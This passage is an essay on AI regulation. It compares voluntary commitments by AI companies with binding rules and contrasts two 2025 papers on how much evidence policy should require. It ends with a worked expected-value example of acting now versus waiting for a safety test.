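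A sceptic can accept this arrangement more easily than an immediate restriction. If the capability is twenty years away, as he believes, the commitment will require little more than the tests until then. Refusing to sign would suggest that he is less sure than he claims. The main weakness is that companies can rewrite voluntary commitments when they become expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Amodei's proposal to let the government block a release would address this. He writes that Anthropic preferred transparency rules at first because laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers, and that the risks have since become clear enough for binding rules.

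*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding rather than hype should guide governments. It also recommends that governments produce more of that understanding, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for problems. On this view, a chief executive's worry is a reason to investigate but a poor basis for a law that could be hard to repeal.

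Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting is itself a choice with consequences. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s also called for better evidence, and used the delay to protect their business. A high standard of proof also makes regulators more likely to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure, however serious they are. Casper and his colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to make companies produce and share evidence.

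The two papers agree about more than their titles suggest, since both want governments to gather evidence actively. They disagree mainly about how much to do before it arrives, and that depends on how long it takes. Return to the delay that costs $500 million and avoids $10 billion, with p at 10%. Acting now brings an average net benefit of $500 million (10% of $10 billion, minus the cost). Suppose instead that the government waits for a perfectly accurate test and imposes the delay only if the test shows danger. It then pays the $500 million only one time in ten, but it may be too late. If x is the probability that a real danger does its damage before the result arrives, the average net benefit of waiting, in billions of dollars, is

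0.1 × 10 × (1 − x) − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 − x

Waiting is better if x is below 45%, so Bommasani and colleagues have the stronger case when a test takes weeks and the danger is probably a year away. But this assumes somebody runs the test. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and the government does nothing without a result, the benefit of waiting halves to at most $475 million. Acting now is then better even with no chance of harm in the meantime. A demand for more evidence is therefore much more convincing from someone who will also require companies to provide it.
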